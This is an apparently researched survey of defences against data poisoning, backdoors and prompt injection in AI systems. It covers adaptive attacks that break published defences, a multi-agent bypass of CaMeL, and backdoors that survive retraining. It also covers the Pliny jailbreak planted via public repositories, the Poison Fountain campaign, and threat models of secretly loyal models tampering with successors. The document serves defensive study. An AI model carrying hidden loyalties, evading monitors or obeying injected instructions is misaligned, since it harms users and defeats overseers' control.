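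*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with nine other defences on five models, using an attacker that rewrites its injections based on which ones succeed. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in normal task completion on four of the five models. Defences that interfered less with normal tasks did worse against the rewritten attacks. One filter blocked every standard injection against GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded.

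Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was less specific. Standard injections against an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43% of the time when the user had named the exact action and its details, and 88% when the user had asked for something like "do everything on my to-do list". CaMeL is presumably least useful for such open-ended requests, because its privileged model has to write the plan without seeing the list.

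*INFUSE* (2026) found no clear benefit from this approach when it tested two system-level defences on agents that run commands on a computer. One was a simplified version of CaMeL that kept the policy based on the user's request but replaced the interpreter and the quarantined model with a check on commands. In nine of ten comparisons, the defences did not reduce successful attacks by a statistically significant amount. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations of the defences. A likely reason for the result is that a single command can do almost anything on a computer, so a policy has to be either very strict or very permissive.

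The guarantees also don't carry over when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another summarised the results, and the last sent the summary to a colleague. Although each agent followed its own rules, a hostile instruction in the database reached the last agent as part of its request. That agent's privileged model therefore treated the instruction as trusted and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

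The proposed remedy is a protocol that passes trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In simulated tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the new protocol. The separate CaMeLs stopped nearly every attack in the test even though they no longer offered any guarantee. The new protocol lowered task completion, but less for the most capable models. One of its designers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL.

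### Rate limits, logs and drift checks

Restrictions let some attacks through, and the operator then has to notice them. A *rate limit* caps how many inputs or reports one account may submit. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker limited to 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. But an attacker with 50 accounts gets 1,000 attempts. A rate limit therefore works only to the extent that different accounts belong to different people, and attackers can buy more accounts on the black market that Bursztein describes.

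Logs record what a system received and did. If someone reads them and the attacker can't alter them, they can show when an attack began and whom it affected, but they don't stop it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Anyone with such access could probably change logs stored on the same machines, so it makes sense to keep them elsewhere.

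A *drift check* compares a system's recent behaviour with its past behaviour. Suppose staff at an email company check a random sample of 10,000 delivered messages each week and normally find about 100 that the filter should have blocked. Chance alone moves this count by about 10 in a typical week, so a count of 130 would be a clear warning. But an attack that hides one contractor's bid will probably not show up in the count.

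Comparing each week's count only with the previous week's can miss a gradual attack. If spammers raise the count by five a week, no single step stands out, yet after 20 weeks the filter misses twice as much spam. A comparison with a fixed reference period would probably catch this after about six weeks, but staff would have to be sure that the period was clean.

Some monitors track a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which simple probes of this activity detected that a backdoor was about to act, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99. Some of the probes were built without knowledge of the trigger, which suggests that detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. However, researchers had deliberately backdoored the models in these tests, and a probe with an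 area that close to 1 can still raise too many false alarms for a busy service.

Measurements on real products are scarce. The best are probably Anthropic's, in which added safeguards reduced the success rate of prompt injections against coding and browsing agents. Comparable figures for rate limits, logs and drift checks are hard to find, and most official advice about them seems to rest on judgement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends continuous monitoring and resilient design for AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls its 2026 overview of agent security preliminary and says it draws on discussions with security experts. The advice is reasonable, since these practices are inexpensive and have a long history in other software, but nobody yet knows how much harm they prevent in AI systems.

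### Rolling back to a clean version

An operator who discovers an attack can replace the model with an earlier version. Suppose a company retrains its spam filter at the end of every week and keeps all the old versions. Spammers start sending false reports in week 10, and staff notice in week 16 that too much spam is getting through. The newest saved version, from week 15, was trained on six weeks of false reports. Staff need the version from week 9, but they can't identify it from the date they noticed the problem, so they have to work out from the logs when the false reports began. If they guess week 12, they will restore the version from week 11, which was trained on two weeks of false reports.

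Restoring the old θ isn't enough either, because the false reports are still in the training data D and the next weekly retraining will use them again. The staff can try to filter them out, which is difficult, or restore D from week 9 as well. Restoring D is safer but discards six weeks of honest reports, so the filter loses what it learned about every new kind of spam that appeared in that time. Going back even further gives more protection against an attack that started earlier than anyone thinks, but reduces accuracy further.

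A backdoor makes this worse. If the spammers are training the filter to accept messages containing an odd phrase that they haven't used yet, accuracy doesn't fall, and nobody has a reason to look for a clean version. The company therefore needs to establish which versions are clean in advance, for example by testing a version on mail that trusted staff have labelled and storing a copy that outsiders cannot change. This test would still miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in that mail.

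There may also be no clean version to restore. If a company fine-tuned a downloaded model that already had a backdoor, every version it can roll back to has the backdoor too. For an agent, rolling back the model may not help. In the attack on ChatGPT's memory, the hostile instruction was in the user's saved data, so replacing θ would not have removed it.

### Repair by retraining

If no clean version exists, the remaining choice is to train the backdoor out, but ordinary methods have a poor record. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anthropic researchers in which backdoors survived fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that their signature-based backdoors can also survive further gradient descent.

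More specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which applies adversarial pressure to the model's internal activity instead of its input. In researchers' tests, it improved backdoor removal without using the trigger. The researchers could measure the improvement because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can run the same training but can't directly check whether it worked.

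## The argument that no strong defence is established

Whether any defence counts as strong depends on what the word requires. Four conditions seem reasonable:

- **Threat model.** The defence covers what likely adversaries can actually do. Tolerating small changes to pixels isn't enough for a car if someone can project a false road sign in front of it.
- **Survival.** The defence comes with a proof, or it has withstood determined adaptive attack.
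- **Scale.** It works on systems as large as the ones people use. A filter that requires training 100,000 small networks does not.
- **Cost.** Operators can live with the loss of accuracy, speed or usefulness. A model that refuses every request is safe from prompt injection, but nobody would want it.

A proof establishes that a defence is secure under stated assumptions, while surviving attacks is only provisional evidence of security. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Surviving attacks is still a fair standard. The ciphers that protect online banking have no unconditional proof of security either, and people trust them because cryptographers have tried for decades to break them and failed.

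### The five premises

The argument that no defence meets all four conditions has five premises:

1. Developers cannot fully verify the data their models learn from.
2. Filters miss some of the poisoned data.
3. Certificates cover too little to protect large models.
4. Defences without a proof tend to fall to adaptive attack.
5. Operational controls move trust from the model to something else, such as a policy, a label or a person, without removing the need for it.

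The argument depends mostly on the premise about adaptive attack. That premise applies to nearly all defences, because few have a proof, and it is supported by past results rather than a theorem.

### The record of adaptive evaluations

The earliest evidence comes from image classifiers. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarially altered inputs. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated several defences that relied on hiding the information attackers use to search for effective alterations. Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more defences in 2020. Vassilev and colleagues list these three evaluations and say that many proposed defences against evasion have been ineffective against stronger attacks.

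Defences for language models have done no better. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against prompt injection in 2025, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every one.

Later that year, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden help from the model. The developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates close to zero.

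| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% against each |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | Over 90% against three, 71% against the other |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% against one; the other bypassed in every case |

Defences could do far worse on the new tests than on the old ones. On a standard benchmark of fixed attacks, injections succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist them, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set. An automated search succeeded in 69% of the same scenarios.

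Some gaps are smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed and best adaptive attack on each of several defences, using a model with four billion parameters. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. However, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that had looked best against fixed attacks.

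*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer attack. An automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that withstood the attack was a check in ordinary software outside the model.

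*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2025 work, but it tested seven models instead of published defences. The team wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent does a job for its user, such as booking a tutoring session, while an attacker tries to make it perform an unrelated action, such as logging someone's blood pressure. The attacker was a group of cooperating AI agents with up to 320 tries per scenario.

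When Google's Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack, six of the seven models resisted it in at most 10% of scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon itself, the seventh, resisted it in 66%, or 87% if the attacker had only 150 tries. Recent Gemini models had seemed much safer because attacks that people devised for a public competition worked on them less than 1% of the time. But the tests differed in more than the attacker, since the competition attacks were old ones being reused and had harmful goals.

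Defenders did worse against more capable attacking models. Averaged over the seven targets, the share of scenarios in which the target withstood 150 tries was 42.1% when Gemini 3.6 Flash attacked and 23.1% when Gemini 4 Argon did. In this comparison, none of the three weaker Gemini attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. A model that withstands today's attackers may therefore fail against more capable ones next year, even if nobody changes it.

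### Why progress is hard to make and to measure

In 2025 Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move from classifiers to language models had set the field back. Researchers who studied image classifiers could limit the adversary to changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and then count the classifier's mistakes. Defending against even these limited changes is still a largely unsolved problem. With a language model, the adversary may write anything, and judges disagree about which outputs are harmful. It also isn't always clear what should count as an attack. For example, someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence gets harmful text without finding a new weakness.

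This makes defences harder to build, because adversarial training and certificates for images both depend on a bounded set of changes. The methods that find the worst change to an image also work poorly on text. In 2025 people were still better than software at finding attacks on language models.

Defences are also hard to evaluate. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A defence that uses the same judge to block answers would automatically get a perfect score. Companies also update their hosted models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could produce little meaningful progress. They advise researchers who want scientific understanding to study small, formally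 defined problems, arguing that anyone who can't solve those has little hope of solving the larger ones.

Some of this has since changed. In the scenarios of Kurakin and colleagues, an attack succeeds only if the agent calls a particular tool with almost exactly the right details, so a short program can check for success without a judge. Automated attacks have also become much more effective. Both changes make it easier to show that a defence is weak, but neither bounds the problem a defender has to solve.

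Repeating other people's tests may even have become harder. Kurakin and colleagues report that researchers rarely release their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse. The only public attacker the team could find and rerun succeeded in two of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external protections switched on. A version of the team's own attacker succeeded in six with only 25 tries per scenario, so anyone who relied on the public one would have thought the product safer than it was.

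Vassilev and colleagues are similarly cautious about existing defences. They name three kinds that have proved resilient against evasion: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical logic to prove facts about a network's outputs. All three reduce accuracy in exchange for robustness and need extra computation, and formal verification is hard to apply to large networks. They call defence against targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging". They also say that current mitigations don't fully protect against every prompt injection technique, and suggest that designers of any application that reads untrusted material may want to assume prompt injection can happen.

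Vassilev and colleagues argue that no strong defence is established because common learning algorithms lack the kind of security proof that is standard in cryptography. Developers therefore adopt most mitigations because they appear to work, and a new attack can show that they don't. They also complain that researchers test defences under such different assumptions that the results are rarely comparable. They want anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it and to report its effects on both accuracy and robustness.

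### Objections to the premises about data

A developer who avoids strangers' data can still be vulnerable if the system retrains. A factory, for instance, can train a detector of cyberattacks on readings from its own sensors, but detectors of this type often retrain on new readings as the plant's behaviour drifts. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which an adversary who has corrupted a sensor gradually trains the detector to accept the signals that a later attack will produce. The premise is weaker for a system that trains once, on data that no outsider could have touched, but few language models are trained this way.

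Unverified data may also be clean. In their search for real cases of adversarial machine learning, Raff and colleagues looked specifically for poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge of the system and found none. The false reports that Bursztein described at Gmail seem to be an example, so the search may have been too narrow or its definitions too strict. Good poisoning is also hard to notice. Even so, the premise shows only that developers cannot rule poisoning out, not how often it happens.

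The premise that filters miss some poison is true but weak, because a filter can still stop an attack if too little gets through. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the adversary has to submit 250,000, which is a serious obstacle for someone with a few web pages. The premise matters more when the adversary designs the poison with filters in mind, because detection rates can then collapse. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, the judges and word-frequency filters caught at most 6% of the poison.

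### Certificates as real guarantees

Certificates offer more protection than the premise implies. A certificate is the only kind of protection that a cleverer attacker cannot defeat, provided its assumptions hold, and some certificates are large enough to be useful. For at least half of the test requests, the certificate for Ghitu and Wicker's tool-choosing agent covered up to 248 changed examples out of 50,000. That is enough to cover a realistic threat. If a company had 250 contractors write 200 examples each, no single dishonest contractor could make the agent call a different valid tool on those requests.

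The same system does poorly on the other conditions, since it needs 500 copies of the model and its certificate doesn't cover pretraining. Vassilev and colleagues note a similar problem with formal verification in avionics and cryptography, where it is so expensive that companies mainly use it when regulations require it.

The claim that certificates cover too little is fair for large language models today, but less fair for small classifiers. Levine and Feizi's vote among 1,200 models that read handwritten digits had a median certificate in the hundreds. It got about 96% of the digits right, while an ordinary network gets more than 99%. Some users might accept those few extra mistakes per hundred digits.

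### Whether the tests favour attackers

Researchers who test defences give themselves advantages that few criminals have. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. When they attacked detectors, their software had access to the detector's suspicion score for each attempt. They chose a suitable attack for each defence and tested the defences separately, whereas companies usually run several together.

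Google's tests also favoured the attackers in other ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini models and gave the attackers a library of strategies that had worked on an older version. The attackers' goals were harmless actions, which gave the models less reason to refuse than a request to delete files would have. The researchers chose harmless goals to separate a model's ability to ignore instructions from strangers from its ability to recognise dangerous actions.

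The evidence is also affected by selection, because researchers pick defences they expect to break and a paper reporting a failed attack is harder to publish. If the 12 defences of 2025 had been a random sample, 12 failures out of 12 would show with 95% confidence that at most about 22% of similar defences are robust. They weren't a random sample, so the results don't support even that conclusion.

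These advantages matter less than one might expect. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a secret prompt and compares the two runs. Attacks on it succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, and still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. The human competitors also succeeded, despite having limited information and feedback. Stacking several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

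An attacker doesn't need a large laboratory either. When Kurakin and colleagues used GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, as the attacker, it beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89% of scenarios within 150 tries, but Gemini 4 Argon in only about 3%. The attackers in these tests couldn't see the written reasoning of the model they were attacking. When the researchers let a weaker attacker see it, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance within 150 tries fell from 100% to 92%.

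Some researchers, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, think probabilistic protection is good enough, and for many products it probably is. Nasr and colleagues agree that a detector that stops lazy attackers is worth having. This justifies using weak defences but doesn't make them strong. The measured success rates shouldn't be read as an ordinary criminal's chance of success, but the claim that unproven defences tend to fail still holds up fairly well.

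### Restrictions that hold whatever the model does

The strongest objection is that operational controls can work even when an attacker has fooled the model. An agent without permission to send email, for example, cannot send any. In the tests described in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the defence that held used ordinary code to check the model's answers before they reached the user, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the true leak rate below 0.02% with 95% confidence. The attempts were not independent because the attacker kept learning, but that makes the result more impressive.

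The premise is correct that these controls move trust, but this gives the conclusion little support. The operator does have to trust the permission system or the code that checks the answers. The same is true of any lock, and the move is worthwhile if the new object of trust is easier to check than the old one. A programmer can read and test a hundred lines of code, which nobody can do with billions of parameters.

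These controls are limited because the properties they guarantee are narrow. A program can look for a known password in an answer, but no simple program can tell whether a summary of a contract is misleading. Systems that try to cover more, such as CaMeL, depend on labels showing which data to trust. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how these labels can be wrong. Most such systems trust whatever the user types, so if a stranger tricks the user into pasting in hostile text, the software treats it as the user's own. One of these systems, FIDES, also treats unlabelled data as trusted.

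Narisetty and colleagues also warn that developers have mostly tested these systems on fixed attacks, the method that made many other defences look good before they failed. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permission rules. Standard injections against a small open model succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack did no better against Progent, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This was one handwritten attack on one weak model, so the result is encouraging but limited. The *AutoDojo* comparison is also encouraging, since CaMeL did best overall against an attacker that rewrote its injections.

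The argument's conclusion is therefore too broad. For a few specific properties, such as "this agent cannot send email", a simple restriction meets all four conditions, as long as the operator can do without the forbidden action and the restriction has no gaps. For the general behaviour of a large model that learns from strangers or reads what they write, no defence yet meets all four. The argument also mostly covers defences one at a time. A combination could meet conditions that none of its parts meets alone, and researchers have tested few combinations against adaptive attack.

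### None established and none possible

Twenty years of broken defences don't prove that a good one cannot exist. Proving that would take a theorem, and the existing impossibility theorems all have conditions. Vassilev and colleagues say only that fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible *without additional assumptions*.

| What is impossible | When the result holds | What it leaves open |
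|---|---|---|
| Guaranteeing an error rate below ε when the adversary writes a share ε/(1 + ε) of the data | The algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs | Using knowledge about the data |
| Finding every backdoor with a filter | The filter assumes nothing about the data or the attack | Filters whose assumptions are true |
| Detecting certain planted backdoors | The adversary controls training, and certain cryptographic problems are hard | Attacks by poisoning alone, and removal without detection |
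| Recognising every input unlike the training data | Such inputs overlap with ordinary ones | Cases with no overlap |
| Training away a behaviour so that no prompt triggers it | Training leaves it some probability, and prompts can be of any length | Checks outside the model, and prompts too hard to find |

The entry on planted backdoors differs slightly from the official account, in which Vassilev and colleagues describe the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues as "information-theoretically" undetectable. That would mean that even unlimited computing power could not reveal them, but the proofs assume that the defender's computing power is limited.

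The result about prompts is the most discouraging for developers who rely on training. A simplified version treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, with the bad one starting at a probability of one in a million. If the attacker can write sentences that are each ten times as likely to appear in the bad writer's text as in the good writer's, each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad writer by ten. After six sentences the two writers are equally likely, and after eight the bad one is about 99% likely. If the developer trains the model until the starting probability is one in a billion, the attacker needs three more sentences to reach the same point.

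A real model may not behave like such a mixture, and an operator can limit the length of prompts. More importantly, the theorem shows that a bad prompt exists, not that anyone can find it. Every encrypted message likewise has a key that opens it, but encryption is safe because finding the key would take too long. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence could be secure in this way, but not if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. No defence for language models has yet been shown to take nearly as much effort to break as a cipher.

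Other theorems show that one problem is as hard as another without showing that either is impossible. Vassilev and colleagues cite Tramèr's proof that detecting adversarial inputs is equivalent to classifying them correctly. Suppose a detector and a classifier together never accept and mislabel an input within a distance r of a clean one. Given an altered input within r/2 of a clean original, one could search everything within r/2 of the altered input for something the detector accepts, and use its label. The search will succeed because the clean original is in range. Whatever it finds is within r of the original, so the label must be right. The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof means that a developer who can't build a robust classifier shouldn't expect a robust detector to be easy to build.

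Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof that no model-based detector can block every forbidden output. Part of the difficulty is that harmless pieces can add up to something harmful. Kurakin and colleagues take an example from David Glukhov and colleagues, in which listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks but together make a ransomware attack. A detector might catch the attack if it keeps track of all three steps, but not if it sees each one in a separate session.

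The need for accuracy may also limit defences. Papernot and colleagues present a "no free lunch" theorem, according to which a model that learns from limited data has to trade some accuracy for resilience. The theorem does not establish how much this trade-off could ease with more data.

Computer security has escaped a long run of failed defences at least once. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a form on a website, and the database runs them. Narisetty and colleagues recount that the solution was to change how programs send commands to databases, after better detection of malicious text had failed to solve the problem. The program now fixes the structure of the command before adding the user's text, so the database can't treat that text as a command. This worked because a database language has a grammar that separates commands from data. English has no such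 grammar, and nobody has yet trained a language model to separate them reliably.

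## How to divide effort between the two kinds of defence

No defence yet secures the general behaviour of a large model, so an organisation has to choose which partial defences to pay for. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should start with operational defences and leave robust models for later, because a robust model makes extra mistakes on ordinary inputs every day, while attacks may be rare. They compare expected costs to determine when a robust model is worth the extra mistakes.

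### The break-even accuracy

Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust one has accuracy B, and a share p of all inputs is hostile. A mistake on an ordinary input costs c, and a mistake on a hostile input costs r times as much. Raff and colleagues assume that every hostile input fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is wrong no more often on hostile inputs than on others. The expected cost per input is then

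ordinary model: c × [(1 − p)(1 − A) + r × p]

robust model: c × (1 − B) × [(1 − p) + r × p]

These are equal when

B = A × (1 − p) / (1 − p + r × p)

If accuracy is 95%, 1% of inputs are hostile, and hostile and ordinary mistakes cost the same (r = 1), B is 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05%, so a robust model that gives up even one percentage point of accuracy is not worth having. If a hostile mistake costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one (r = 100), B falls to 0.9405/1.99, or about 47%.

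Judged by the second figure, the 95% filter is worse than one that tosses a coin, which would be right 50% of the time and which no spammer could influence. When the formula gives a result like that, the organisation should probably look for a way to keep hostile inputs from reaching the model, or to limit the damage each one does.

The table shows how much this can change the choice. It gives the total harm over 10,000 inputs, measured in ordinary mistakes, for an ordinary model with 95% accuracy and a robust one with 90%. A hostile mistake again counts as 100 ordinary ones.

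| Hostile inputs that reach the model | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,495 | 1,990 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1,099 |
| 1 | 600 | 1,010 |

The robust model is still slightly cheaper if an operational defence stops 90 of the 100 hostile inputs, but the ordinary model is the better choice if the defence stops 99. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card at sign-up, adding hand-written rules, and retraining regularly so that attacks built against the old model stop working.

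Robust training also costs more at the start. Raff and colleagues put the extra computation at 100 to more than 1,000 times the ordinary amount, well above the elevenfold increase for a ten-round search. Suppose the extra cost is $100,000, every mistake costs $1, 1% of inputs are hostile, and the robust model has 94.5% accuracy against the ordinary model's 95%. The robust model saves less than half a cent per input, so it has to handle about 22 million inputs to recover the extra cost.

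### Weak points in the calculation

No real model is as robust as the calculation assumes. The CIFAR-100 leader on RobustBench was right on 75.22% of unaltered photographs but only 42.66% of attacked ones. If costs are equal, it is worth using instead of an ordinary network with 80% accuracy only when more than about 10% of inputs are hostile. The threshold would be 6% if the model were perfectly robust, so correcting the assumption strengthens the case against robust models.

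Assuming that every attack fools the ordinary model also overstates the advantage of robust models. Raff and colleagues cite tests in realistic settings where attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time.

More seriously, the calculation treats p as fixed, although spammers send more of whatever gets through. If word spread that a filter was weak and the hostile share rose from 1% to 10%, the break-even accuracy with equal costs would drop from 94.05% to 85.5%. An organisation that measures p before anyone notices the weakness will underestimate what robustness is worth. Raff and colleagues accept part of this. They want every company to include robustness in its long-term plan because, as ordinary security improves, attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest way in.

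They also recommend checking a random sample of the model's predictions by hand to put an upper limit on p. If staff check 3,000 predictions and find no attacks, p is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided they can recognise an attack. But if a hostile mistake does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, even p = 0.1% would justify a robust model with 86.4% accuracy. Sampling therefore cannot determine whether a robust model is worthwhile when attacks are rare and very harmful.

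Raff and colleagues want some organisations to build robust models now: governments and their suppliers, banks, other especially valuable targets, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. One of their cases is Cylance, an antivirus product that anyone could install and take apart. Researchers worked out which text its detector associated with safe files, and adding that text to malicious files got them past the detector. Robust learning was one of the few remedies available, because the company could not control who had the model. In another case, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. The better remedy in that case was a different way of proving identity.

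### Surveys of organisations

p matters a great deal here, and Raff and colleagues estimate it mostly by judgement. They put it at about zero for poisoning. The survey results are confusing.

In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations. Poisoning was the organisations' largest concern, but only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but when asked for details, only five people (3.6% of all respondents) described an attack on machine learning. The others who said yes gave no usable details or described data breaches, stolen computing power and other ordinary security problems.

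Even the five are doubtful. Two described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and did not think anyone had caused them on purpose. In the clearest case of poisoning, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Signing each labelled example would not have helped, because these employees were authorised to write the labels.

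In a later survey, 26% of 3,001 security managers in the US and UK said their organisations had been victims of data poisoning (Security Boulevard, *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI*, 2025), compared with only 1.4% of practitioners who described a case in the 2022 survey. Attacks may well have become more common, but differences in who answered and what they counted seem a more likely explanation for so large a rise in three years. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* describes poisoning as something attackers "seek" to do, so the figure may include failed attempts. ISMS.online, which commissioned the survey, sells a compliance platform.

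These surveys may also undercount attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that there are no clear methods for detecting and attributing attacks on a model's integrity. A company with a well-made backdoor in its model would answer "no" to any of these surveys because it wouldn't know the backdoor was there.

### Attempts and effects

Attempted prompt injections are easier to count than successful ones. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl for hidden or visible instructions to AI systems. They confirmed about 12,000 instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. Site operators had placed most of them. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,300, few of which were meant for theft. Some 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to expose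 AI visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation.

The instructions also seldom worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. However, Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they would have missed attackers who worded their instructions differently, as skilled attackers presumably would.

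Some false claims have clearly reached users. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page with an entirely invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the title, the chatbots probably hadn't been trained on the page, because developers don't retrain their models overnight. They more likely found it through a live search, in which case deleting the page would solve the problem, though it wouldn't repair a poisoned θ. Live search may also explain a case in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), in which an online group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report, falsely, that President Trump had died of rabies.

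Banerjee and Aarne describe the best candidate for a successful attack on a leading model's training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote. If that account is accurate, one person with no inside access planted a backdoor in a widely used model, so "about zero" looks too low for public training data.

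### The Poison Fountain campaign

In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, a project that openly asks website owners to help poison AI training data. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project gives owners links to hide in their pages, where programs collecting training data will follow them. The links lead to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. A source told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies. The group's stated aim is to damage machine intelligence, which it considers a threat to humanity.

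The campaign is good evidence of intent, but nobody had shown that it had an effect when Landymore wrote. Nobody outside the project knew how many sites had joined or whether developers could easily filter out the code.

The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor is little evidence that Poison Fountain will succeed, because the campaign aims to make models worse at programming in general, not only when a trigger appears. Its poisoned data would have to outweigh all the working code in the training data, along with any later training on programs that pass their tests. The campaign is also public, so developers know to look for it. A developer would worry more about a quieter group with a narrower aim.

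### Hidden loyalties in advanced models

Some researchers think that past attacks are a poor guide for the most advanced models, because the attackers who matter most have had little reason to act yet. Their main concern is *secret loyalty*. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses this term for cases where someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a government, a company or an executive at the developer. Some loyalties would become active only after the model receives a password, while others would influence it all the time.

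Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They expect few attacks from ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or theft. Surveys of companies mostly reflect ordinary crime, so they provide little evidence about the threat from states and insiders.

The institute's report proposes four layers of defence:

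- infrastructure security, such as requiring several people to approve any change to the training data or the deployed model
- data auditing, which combines filters with records of where the data came from
- model auditing, both by questioning the model and by examining its parameters
- AI control, which treats the model as possibly compromised and limits and monitors what it can do

Nearly all of this is operational, so Banerjee and Aarne agree with Raff and colleagues that most of the effort should go outside the learning algorithm. They differ mainly over how much effort the threat deserves.

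Banerjee and Aarne called all four layers significantly underdeveloped, and AI control the least developed. They thought current models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker without a trigger, though they expected this might change soon. They were unsure whether an outsider could create such a sophisticated loyalty by poisoning web pages.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is even more tentative. It calls itself a rough research note and says that such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors. The note distinguishes three levels of security at an AI company:

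| | Audits of the trained model | Nobody can secretly swap the deployed model | Tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

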